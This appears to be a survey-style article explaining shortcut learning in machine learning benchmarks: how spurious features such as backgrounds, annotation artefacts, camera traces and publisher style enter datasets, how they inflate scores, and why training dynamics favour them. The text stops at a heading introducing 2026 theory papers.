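# Shortcut learning and spurious features in benchmark datasets

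## What is a shortcut, and how can it raise a benchmark score?

In machine learning, a shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on a test without using the skill the test is meant to measure. In the usual example, most photographs of cows show them on grass, so a program meant to recognise cows can label most of the pictures correctly by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Nobody can tell from the score alone which rule the program used. Researchers have found shortcuts in systems that classify images, judge arguments, read chest X-rays and flag fake news. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought these cases together under one name, and later surveys build on its account.

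### Benchmarks and random splits

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare models. An item might be a photograph labeled "cow" or an exam question with four options. The score is often accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. Accuracy is hard to interpret without the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from guessing, or 33.3% when there are three equally common options.

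To build a classical benchmark, researchers collect items, attach the right answer (the label) to each, and randomly split the collection into a training set and a test set. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* explains that developers may do anything with the training set, and that their models are ranked by their scores on the test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), this has become the dominant way of evaluating models, and researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best existing score.

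The test set is used to detect rote learning, because a model that has only memorized the training answers fails on new items. Since the data is split at random, the training and test sets come from the same source and have the same make-up. This kind of test is called an in-distribution test, or "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

The random split is also the weak point. If nine in ten cow photographs in the collection show grass, then roughly nine in ten will show it in both the training set and the test set. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) explains that a model that relies on the grass does well in the evaluation, and the problem stays hidden until somebody tries the model on data without the correlation. A bigger test set from the same source doesn't help, since it has the same proportion of grass.

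Chemists had a version of this problem because their datasets contain many molecules with closely related structures. A random split puts near-copies of the test molecules in the training set, but in practice the model has to make predictions about new compounds. *Splytters* (2026) describes how chemists began splitting the data by core structure instead.

Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of web text, and evaluators often test them on a benchmark without training them on its items. A model can still score higher by using regularities in the test items if its general training taught it the same associations.

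### Intended features, spurious features and artefacts

A feature is any piece of information in an item, such as the outline of an animal, the colour behind it, or a word in a sentence. An intended feature is one that a solution using the skill under test would rely on. A spurious feature predicts the label in one dataset, but doesn't predict it in the same way, or at all, where people need the skill. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious feature and scores well on the benchmark. Shortcuts are part of the model, so a dataset can contain many spurious features that a particular model doesn't use.

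An artefact is a pattern in a dataset that comes from how the data were collected, written or labelled. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) formally defines it as a feature that correlates with the label in the dataset but would not in an idealised sample from the true task.

Some spurious features do not come from how the data was gathered. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of sorting bird photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. If only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature, the signature is an artefact. Water in the background is different because waterbirds do spend more time on water. Steinmann and colleagues still count it as spurious, since the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics. If the task were to classify birds by habitat,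 the background would be the intended feature and the bird's characteristics would be spurious.

The word "spurious" therefore depends on a purpose, and researchers use it loosely. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found only 12 that used the statistical meaning, a correlation without causation. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it would not hold on new data; 104 papers called it irrelevant to the task, 80 harmful, and 53 unlike what a human would use (some papers gave several reasons). This ambiguity is manageable for a benchmark as long as its designers have stated which skill they want to measure, but if they haven't, nobody can settle whether a model "cheated".

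### Which rules pass which tests

Geirhos and colleagues sort all the rules a model could adopt according to which tests they pass. They illustrate this with small images, each showing a white star or a white moon. In the training images, stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and moons are always at the top left or bottom right.

| Kind of rule | Example | Training set | In-distribution test | Position changed |
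| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-solution | say "star" at any white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting rule | recall each training image | passes | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | go by position | passes | passes | fails |
| Intended solution | go by shape | passes | passes | passes |

When they trained a simple three-layer network on these images, it easily classified new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the label, because it had learned to classify by position. That rule fit the training data, and so did counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller than the stars. Position, pixel count and shape all predict the label correctly on in-distribution images, so no amount of in-distribution testing can show which one a network has learned.

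An out-of-distribution test, which uses items from another source or alters the cue, can separate a shortcut from the intended rule, but only if the change affects the two rules differently. Moving the stars and moons around exposes a rule based on position but not one that counts pixels, while varying their size exposes the pixel-counting rule but not the position rule. Bell and Wang object that researchers who ask for rules that "generalise" rarely specify to which data, and that no rule works on every possible dataset.

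An early example of this pattern is Clever Hans, a German horse that appeared to do arithmetic in public in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst demonstrated that Hans was responding to involuntary movements his trainer was unaware of making. Hans could not answer when he could not see the questioner's face. More exhibitions with the trainer in full view could not have shown whether Hans was doing arithmetic or responding to these movements.

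### A score of 67.3% with no skill

Take a benchmark of 1,000 items with three options each. In 600 of them a cue, perhaps a telltale word, singles out one option, and that option is right 90% of the time. The other 400 carry no cue. A model that has learned the cue and nothing else follows it where it can and guesses elsewhere:

- 600 cued items × 0.90 = 540 correct
- 400 uncued items × 1/3 ≈ 133 correct
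- total ≈ 673 of 1,000, or 67.3%

If the 600 cued items are rewritten so that the cue lands on the right option one time in three, as it would by chance, the same model answers 200 of them correctly instead of 540. The score falls to 33.3%, the level expected from guessing.

A model with some real skill might solve 510 items outright and guess on the remaining 490. It would also get about 673 right, so the two models would tie on a leaderboard. Only the rewritten items distinguish them, because the skilled model still scores 67.3% on those.

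In general, suppose a share *p* of the items carries a cue that gives the right answer with probability *a*, and guessing succeeds with probability *c*. A model that follows the cue where it appears and guesses elsewhere scores *pa* + (1 − *p*)*c*. The cue therefore adds *p*(*a* − *c*) over guessing, which is 34 points in this example. An equally reliable cue present in only 5% of the items would add less than 3 points, so finding an artefact in a benchmark is not enough reason to discard its scores without knowing how common the artefact is.

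Real figures can be close to the invented ones. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small classifier scored 61.6% on the SNLI dataset without seeing the premises. The baseline was 33.3%, and the score with both sentences was 89.4%.

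### Memorised items, leaked labels and background knowledge

Shortcuts are easy to confuse with other ways of scoring above one's skill, and the remedies differ.

A model memorises when the test item was in its training data and it recalls the answer. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes base models (language models before any further training as assistants) that reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers absent from their input. In a music task, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks but the task instructions omit. Keeping test items secret helps prevent memorisation but not shortcuts, because secret items written by the same people with the same habits carry the same cue.

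In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tried to distinguish shortcut use from memorisation in eight large language models. They deleted every noun from inference items and measured how much of the models' above-chance accuracy remained. On MNLI, a crowd-written benchmark with well-known cues, the models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of it. On ANLI, whose writers had to fool strong models, they kept 14% to 29%.

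If memorization explained this, models should be more accurate on items whose text appears in training data than on the rest. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 80 such comparisons and found a clear difference in seven, some favoring the items found in training data and some favoring the others. They also found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round in one public training corpus, compared with 21% of MNLI's, even though ANLI is the benchmark on which accuracy fell sharply.

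Their best evidence is a set of 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models can have seen. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items that avoid its cues. When they instead removed the function words, the small words such as "not" that carry the cues, the advantage reversed, which would not happen if the MNLI-style items were simply easier. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasons before answering, kept similar shares of its performance on the old benchmarks (43% on MNLI, 38% on ANLI). That result rests on 400 items per task, and on the new items Grok showed the same pattern as the other models.

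A leaked label is an answer that accidentally appears in the input in another form. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular corpus of real and fake news in which every article has a subject field and no subject is shared by both real and fake articles. A classifier given only this field reached an F1 of 1.000 (F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score, where 1 is perfect). Deleting the field removes this leak. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), which uses "leakage" more broadly, found it in reviews from 17 scientific fields that together covered 329 affected papers.

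The news corpus also shows that a clean-up can change a score very little. In the test set, 19.4% of articles appeared word for word in the training set, and the name of the agency Reuters appeared in 99.2% of real articles and almost no fake ones. With the subject field already gone, Verma removed the duplicates and the agency name, and F1 fell from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The remaining signal was house style, since all the real articles came from one newswire. Deleting the thousand most predictive words still left an F1 of 0.926. House style is a shortcut in the full sense, and deleting a single column can't remove it. On a separate benchmark of political claims, the same kind of classifier did barely better than chance.

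Background knowledge is harder to classify as a shortcut, because the test may call for it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that models also do well on damaged questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark without the inference cues. This is because a model can answer many of the questions directly from its knowledge of biomedicine. Such knowledge remains true in other datasets, whereas the association between cows and grassy backgrounds may not hold.

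Whether answering from background knowledge counts as skill depends on what the benchmark is said to test. It does if the benchmark is presented as a test of medical knowledge, but not if it is presented as a test of reading a supplied passage, because the model can then score without using the passage. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) make the same distinction in *Benchmark Contamination*, where prior access to information becomes contamination when it lets a system reach the score through something other than the claimed capability. Their example is a private genomics benchmark built from published case reports. A model can recall the answers from those reports even though no benchmark item leaked. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, suggest testing the background knowledge separately and adjusting the score for it.

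### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because reasoning and personality can't be measured directly, as height can. They call such a quantity a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces the idea to Cronbach and Meehl in 1955 and treats two checks as central to it. Scores on different tests of the same ability should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity).

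A score can be repeatable without measuring skill. The 67.3% in the worked example would recur on every fresh sample from the same source. Agreement between tests can also mislead if they were built the same way and contain the same artefact. However, a benchmark that a shortcut can solve does not prove that a given model lacks the skill. Geirhos and colleagues state explicitly that neural networks may well acquire high-level abilities, but they object to inferring those abilities from performance on a dataset.

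Bean and colleagues break the inference from a benchmark score into three parts, which are the phenomenon, the task, and the metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A shortcut would let a model answer the problems correctly without that reasoning, and the metric would not detect it. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences that they reviewed, 78.2% defined the phenomenon, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it.

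## How do shortcuts get into benchmark datasets?

Most spurious features get into a benchmark by accident, through its designers' ordinary decisions about who writes the items, where the images come from and how to assign labels.

### Writers' habits

The best-studied case is a pair of inference datasets, SNLI (about 550,000 sentence pairs) and MultiNLI (about 425,000). Their builders needed far more sentences than they could write themselves, so they paid crowdworkers. For SNLI, each worker read a premise (the caption of a Flickr photo) and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true given the caption (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely not true (contradiction). The worker knew the label before writing each sentence, so the label could influence the wording.

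In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found words that appeared with one label much more often than chance would predict. The table shows some of these words beside the example from SNLI's instructions, which used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Label | Example in the instructions | Words that came to mark the label | What the writers apparently did |
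| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | animal, instrument, outdoors, least | made something specific more general |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | tall, sad, favorite, because | added a plausible detail or a purpose |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | denied the scene or swapped the activity |

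The instructions probably started some of these habits. Their entailment example contains "animals" and "outdoors" and drops the number of dogs, and their neutral example adds a purpose. "Cat" probably marks contradictions because so many of the photographs show dogs.

Hypothesis length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. An easy way to write a true sentence is to delete words from the premise, and 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. No single marker word was very common, but together the cues help explain how a classifier can do so well on SNLI without the premises.

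In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) compared ten datasets built in different ways. The hypothesis alone was most useful for predicting the label in SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written to order. It didn't help at all in three of the five datasets where people only judged ready-made pairs.

But automatic construction can also leave cues. In one dataset, FN+, software replaced a word with a possible paraphrase, and a bad replacement often made the sentence ungrammatical and led to the label "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked samples of 50 hypotheses by hand and found that 88% of those their model had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with only 20% of those it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

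These datasets are old, but as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's noun-deletion experiments showed, large language models in 2026 still profit from their cues.

### Backgrounds and cameras

Image datasets have visible artefacts, such as the grass behind the cows. In ImageNet, a standard collection for image classification, freight cars tend to have graffiti on them. In LAION, a huge collection of captioned images, pictures of cardboard boxes often have watermarks. A careful person could spot these by looking through the pictures, but cameras also leave traces in the pixels that people mostly can't see.

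Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, looked for traces of the camera in the outputs of 47 vision encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers that other parts of a model use. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict the camera's manufacturer from these numbers. An image's content could also reveal the manufacturer, since bird photographers, for example, may prefer particular equipment, so the researchers masked the central 95% of every image. They also made sure that no photographer's pictures were in both the training and test sets.

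Guessing among nine manufacturers would give 11% accuracy. Every encoder trained on images paired with text, such as CLIP, scored above 20%, and some scored above 30%. These scores are too low to identify a camera reliably, but they are well above chance given only a thin border of pixels. Image processing was easier to detect. The best of these encoders exceeded 80% at recognising the level of JPEG compression, sharpening or resizing.

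Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, argue that training produces encoders that register the camera because camera settings correlate with subject matter. In about 40 million LAION images that still had their camera settings attached, pictures with captions about football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. Even a faint trace of the focal length is therefore useful to a model trained to match pictures to captions.

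To test the explanation, they recompressed ImageNet with 22 JPEG settings and assigned one setting to each class. They varied how often images received their class's setting rather than a random one. As the link between class and compression became stronger, the networks they trained got better at recognising the compression, as well as resizing and the make of camera, which the researchers had not linked to anything. Accuracy on ordinary test images eventually fell, while accuracy on test images compressed by the same scheme rose. This pattern is characteristic of a shortcut, and in-distribution testing would have shown only the rise in accuracy.

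It's unclear how much this inflates real benchmark scores, as Stojnić and colleagues acknowledge. In the usual version of ImageNet, compression and class are only weakly associated (Cramér's V is 0.047, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one), and weak artificial links caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. Synthetic images may not solve the problem. A network trained on identically compressed images from the generator Stable Diffusion picked up about as much of this information as one trained on real photographs.

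### Labels tied to a source

The fake-news corpus from the previous section has a more serious flaw. Its 21,417 real articles all come from one newswire, and its 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. No publisher appears in both classes, so a model can label every article in the corpus correctly by identifying its publisher. Verma points out that without pairs of true and false articles from the same publisher, no training objective can distinguish learning to detect false articles from learning to identify publishers.

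Besides the subject-only classifier, Verma used a small-sample probe, which measures how little training data a classifier needs to score well. A classifier trained on 543 articles, 2% of the training set, reached an F1 of 0.933, about 95% of its score with all the data. Verma takes this as a sign of a shallow cue, because performance on tasks that need real inference doesn't usually level off so soon. On its own this is weak evidence, since some legitimate features are also easy to learn. The classifier's word weights are more convincing because they reflect house style. "Said" and the names of weekdays counted towards a "real" label, while "video", "featured image" and "getty images" counted towards "fake".

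Verma also trained models on some topics and tested them on others. The best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. Much of the drop came from the smaller share of fake articles in the new test set, and with the original share restored the classifier scored 0.943. DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with far more capacity, had beaten the linear classifier on the random split with 0.9993, but it scored only 0.689 on the new topics after the same correction. Its validation score, measured on unseen articles from the training topics, was 0.9995 and did not show this weakness. Splitting the articles by date did not show the problem either. The linear classifier still scored 0.991 after the correction, apparently because house style changed little over the period.

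An article's length can also reveal its source. In Ax-to-Grind, a corpus of Urdu news, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, attributes this to the collection method, which paired short news dispatches with longer made-up stories. A model trained on the corpus labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles in another Urdu corpus as fake. Half the articles in that corpus were real, but both kinds run to about 160 or 170 words, longer than the average fake article in Ax-to-Grind. (Haroon gives the macro F1, an average over both classes, as 0.005. The counts imply about 0.34, so 0.005 is probably the F1 for real articles alone.) Length is a plausible cause of the errors, though the two corpora also differ in topic, with more politics in one and more cricket in the other.

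### Questions from templates

Instead of using human writers, designers can have a program fill in question templates. Most questions in VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of indoor videos, are made this way, with answers computed from object counts, positions and room sizes in scans of real rooms. Even if every answer is correct, a model can still guess answers without watching the video, because furnished rooms follow common patterns.

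Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured how predictable some benchmark answers are. Over half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". CV-Bench, a similar benchmark for still images, asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are closer in 60 of the 64 such questions that involve them, and a bookcase is closer in none of the 42 that involve one. Some size questions are nearly as easy to guess, because household objects such as dishwashers hardly vary in size.

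A model can learn these patterns without the test set, because training questions from the same program contain them too. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 questions generated from other rooms using VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

### A test for give-away words

Researchers found most of these artefacts by noticing an odd pattern and counting how often it occurred. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a more general method, based on the strong assumption that no single word should predict the label in a language-understanding task. In a two-label task, each label should be correct for half of the items containing "amazing", because a competent reader knows that the word can occur in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They call a task that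 meets this condition a competency problem, and any word that does predict the label is an artefact.

Their model of how bias gets in is simple. Imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased source, but who throws away a negative example containing "amazing" with probability *r* and draws again. Of 200 candidates with the word, all 100 positive ones survive and 100(1 − *r*) of the negative ones do. The positive share among the survivors is therefore

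1 / (2 − *r*),

which is 50% when *r* is 0 and 67% when *r* is one half. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that anybody writes this way, only that the resulting data look similar.

The test asks whether a word's share of one label is too far from the expected share to be luck. If the word occurs *n* times, the expected share is *p*₀ and the observed share is *p̂*, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*).

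The counts that Poliak and colleagues published for SNLI allow a worked example. They list "sleeping" with 108 occurrences, 88% of them in contradictions. With three equally common labels:

- expected share: 1/3, or 0.333
- standard error: √(0.333 × 0.667 / 108) ≈ 0.045
- *z* ≈ (0.88 − 0.333) / 0.045 ≈ 12

A few of SNLI's 28,000 different words would look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide their 1% significance level by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a *z* of about 5. The *z* for "sleeping" is far above that. The same formula applies to the books in CV-Bench. With an expected share of one half, 60 out of 64 gives a *z* of 7, assuming the questions are independent.

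The formula also shows why a bigger dataset fails more of these tests. If the bias stays constant, *p̂* settles at a fixed distance from *p*₀ while the standard error keeps shrinking, so *z* grows with the square root of *n*. Suppose a word appears in contradictions 36% of the time instead of the expected 33.3%. At 100 occurrences *z* is about 0.6 and at 1,000 it is 1.8, both below the threshold, but at 10,000 it is 5.7, which is above it. Any constant bias, however small, will exceed the threshold with enough data, and collecting more data by the same procedure can't remove it. Hiring more writers helps only where their biases differ, and writers who have all read the same instructions will share some.

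This is how ordinary words end up on the list. In SNLI, "for" and "to" have the highest *z* values for the neutral label, which fits the purpose clauses that writers kept adding.

A word's *z* depends on its frequency as well as the size of its bias, so a word with a high *z* may still help a model little. A word with a 36% share adds very little to a score by itself, though thousands of such words can add up. Gardner and colleagues did find some effect when they gave single words, with no other text, to a model trained on SNLI. The model's probability for the matching label was 8 to 15 points higher for the 50 words with the highest *z* than for the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they admit, so the effect in real sentences could differ.

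### But single words do carry meaning

Many researchers think the starting assumption is too strong. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) considers reviewers who like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. The test treats the two words alike. Yet changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the sentiment, while changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. It's also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

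Eisenstein also uses a toy grammar to show that such correlations don't require biased writers. For "delicious" to be uncorrelated with sentiment, reviewers would have to write "wasn't delicious" exactly as often as "was delicious". Real language is almost never that balanced, so in a large enough sample nearly every word will show a detectable correlation with the label. Deciding which of those correlations are a problem requires knowledge of the task.

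*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, by Joshi, Pan and He (2022), makes the distinction more precise with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing a word changes the label, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word produces the label. In a film review, the director's name scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. In an inference item, "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it but should not rely on it alone. In SNLI, "not" predicts contradiction both because it reverses meanings and because crowdworkers found it a quick way to write a contradiction.

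In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. People rarely spell out the whole context, so a reader needs default assumptions, such as that somebody who receives a gift is pleased. A model could not learn these defaults from a dataset with every such regularity balanced away. Schwartz and Stanovsky also note that balancing single words does not balance pairs such as "very good".

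Gardner and colleagues already concede part of this. They write that using the word "amazing" is sensible if the aim is to classify film reviews accurately, and misleading only if the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Their test is therefore most useful for listing suspect features, which someone who knows the task must then review.

Telling an artefact from a genuine feature can be difficult even in the standard examples. In SNLI, "cat" is often the word that makes a hypothesis about a photograph of a dog false, so it isn't purely an artefact. The artefact is that so many of SNLI's photographs show dogs, which lets a model guess "contradiction" from "cat" without reading the caption.

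## Why do models learn a shortcut when the intended feature is also present?

A spurious feature inflates a benchmark score only if the model relies on it, and in most benchmarks the model could have learned the intended feature instead. For example, a model trained to recognise cows may rely on the grass in a photograph even though the cow is also visible. This happens partly because of the objective that training minimises and partly because of how training minimises it.

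### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to minimize the average loss over the training items. The loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right label less probability, and it depends only on the output and the label. If grass appears behind every cow and behind no other animal, a grass detector and a cow detector have the same loss, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor either one. Geirhos and colleagues describe this as a general property of training a model to tell classes apart, since any feature that separates the classes is enough. Their example is a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard image networks labelled "elephant".

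When the intended feature is hard to detect, a model can reach a lower training loss by relying on the cue instead. If it can correctly identify 80% of animals by shape and 90% by background, it makes fewer errors by using background. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious correlation can improve in-distribution performance.

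A model can use an unreliable cue even when the intended feature is perfectly reliable. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed this with handwritten digits in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They trained a linear classifier to separate 0–4 from 5–9 and gave each image a two-valued "background colour" that tended to match the class. The digits alone were enough to separate the classes perfectly, but the stronger the link between colour and class in training, the worse the classifier did on test images with the link reversed.

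### A worked example with two features

Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1 and each item has two features:

- The spurious feature *s* has size 3 and agrees with the label 90% of the time, so it equals 3*y* on 90% of items and −3*y* on the rest.
- The intended feature *c* has size 1 and always agrees, so it equals *y*.

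The model computes a score, *w*ₛ*s* + *w*ᵢ*c*, and predicts the score's sign. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−*y* × score)). With this loss, each item pushes each weight by *y* times the feature's value, times the probability the model currently gives to the wrong label. If both weights start at zero, that probability is ½ for every item, and the average pushes are

- spurious weight: ½ × (0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3) = 1.2
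- intended weight: ½ × 1 = 0.5

After one step, the weights on *s* and *c* are in the ratio 1.2 to 0.5. On an item with label +1 where the features conflict, *s* is −3 and *c* is +1, so the score is proportional to 1.2 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −3.1. The negative score means the model misclassifies the item, even though *c* predicts the label perfectly.

The model learns the shortcut because the spurious feature is large. If the feature has size *m*, its weight after one training step is proportional to 0.4*m*, and it contributes 0.4*m*² to the score, while the intended feature contributes 0.5. The model therefore misclassifies items where the two features conflict whenever *m* is above about 1.12. If *m* were 1, it would classify those items correctly from the first step.

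With a learning rate of 0.1, the model misclassifies conflicting items for roughly the first 100 steps, then classifies them correctly. If training stops before then, the model scores 90% on an in-distribution test and 0% on conflicting items. If the cue always agreed with the label, the model would never learn to classify conflicting items correctly, because no training item would stop the two weights from growing in a 3 to 1 ratio.

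Recovery is slow because examples stop contributing to learning once the model classifies them correctly. Nagarajan and colleagues identify this as one of two causes of failure in tasks that ought to be easy. The other cause, which remains even with unlimited training, is that gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights. Real images vary, so a linear classifier needs larger weights to fit many of them by shape than to fit a few. If it uses colour for most images, it can keep its weights smaller because it only has to fit the exceptions by shape.

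### Simplicity bias

Neural networks can also learn features that are more than a fixed number in the input, and some of these need a much more complicated boundary between the classes than others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as simpler than another if it can separate the classes using a boundary with fewer straight pieces.

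Shah and colleagues made images by stacking a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. In one class the digit was always 0 and the photograph showed a car; in the other the digit was 1 and the photograph showed a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. But four standard image networks trained on the stacked images all reached 100% using only the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs didn't change their predictions, while randomly swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

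A second experiment, on synthetic data, is more surprising. The simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each of several complex features could predict all of them. Networks trained without the simple feature scored 100% on the test set, but with it added they scored about 95%, even after a search over training settings. The shortcut lowered the in-distribution score, so it can't be the whole explanation that the training objective rewards both kinds of feature equally. The networks also fitted over 98% of their training items, so they must have memorised most of those that the simple feature mispredicted.

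It's less clear how far this applies to real datasets, because Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that spurious features tend to be the simple ones, and nobody can count the pieces in the boundary between "grass" and "no grass".

### Gradient starvation

In the worked example, the spurious feature also slows down the learning of the intended one. After ten steps, the gradient on the intended weight has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.20, whereas without the spurious feature it would still be 0.39. It shrinks faster because the model already assigns 86% probability to the correct label on most items, so those items contribute little to the gradient.

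*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, for the case where common features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed a general account of it in *Gradient Starvation*. They trained a small network to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several standard adjustments did not restore the curved boundary.

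Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, for two features whose learning is linked, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They point out that this starvation can be useful. If the dominant feature also holds in the test data, starvation keeps the network from learning weaker features that would only cause overfitting.

### Predictive features and available features

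"Strength" in this theorem combines two properties that *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates. A feature's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the training labels. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the worked example, the spurious feature is less predictive (90% against 100%) but more available (size 3 against size 1).

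Some reliance on a second feature is justified when the main one is imperfect, so Hermann and colleagues measured how much more each network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier for the same data did. In one experiment, the intended feature was right 90% of the time, and the shortcut feature was right 85% of the time but was 64 times larger. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier did, and the excess was greater in deeper networks. The same pattern appeared in images of a coloured square and a coloured circle, where each shape's colour indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle when it was four times the size of the square, even when the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's.

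This could explain why backgrounds influence models, since they usually fill more of a picture than the animal does. Hermann and colleagues tested this explanation on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background and removing the background's colour each improved accuracy on birds with the "wrong" background.

They also prove that if two features are equally predictive, a network with one layer of ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) is biased towards the more available one, while a linear network is not. The model in the worked example is linear and still relies on the shortcut early in training. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes a network at the end of training.

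### Why a larger model can do worse on the exceptions

An overparameterised model has enough weights to fit every training item, including the exceptions to a cue. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that this capacity can hurt performance. They trained models to tell blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. Most of the blond people are women, so gender is a spurious feature. They measured worst-group error, the error rate for the combination of hair colour and gender on which the model did worst.

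The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit all the training data had a worst-group error above 60%, although their average error was lower. The worst group was blond men, whom the large networks labelled perfectly in training but mostly incorrectly in testing.

This pattern appeared when training gave extra weight to the rare groups. With ordinary training, networks of every size did badly on the worst group. The experiment therefore shows that extra weighting can fail in large networks, but it doesn't show that small networks avoid shortcuts without it.

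Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by counting how many items a model has to memorise. One of their simulations has 3,000 training items, 10% of which break the cue, so a model that follows the cue must memorise 300 exceptions. The intended feature is noisy, and at the noise level they set, even the best rule based on it gets about 16% of items wrong, so a model that uses it must memorise about 476. If training tends towards the solution that needs less memorisation, the model learns the cue. If half the items broke the cue, a model that followed it would have to memorise 1,500. In that balanced case, they found that larger models also did better on the worst group.

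### The 2026 theory papers

Three papers from 2026 try to describe more exactly how training arrives at a shortcut.

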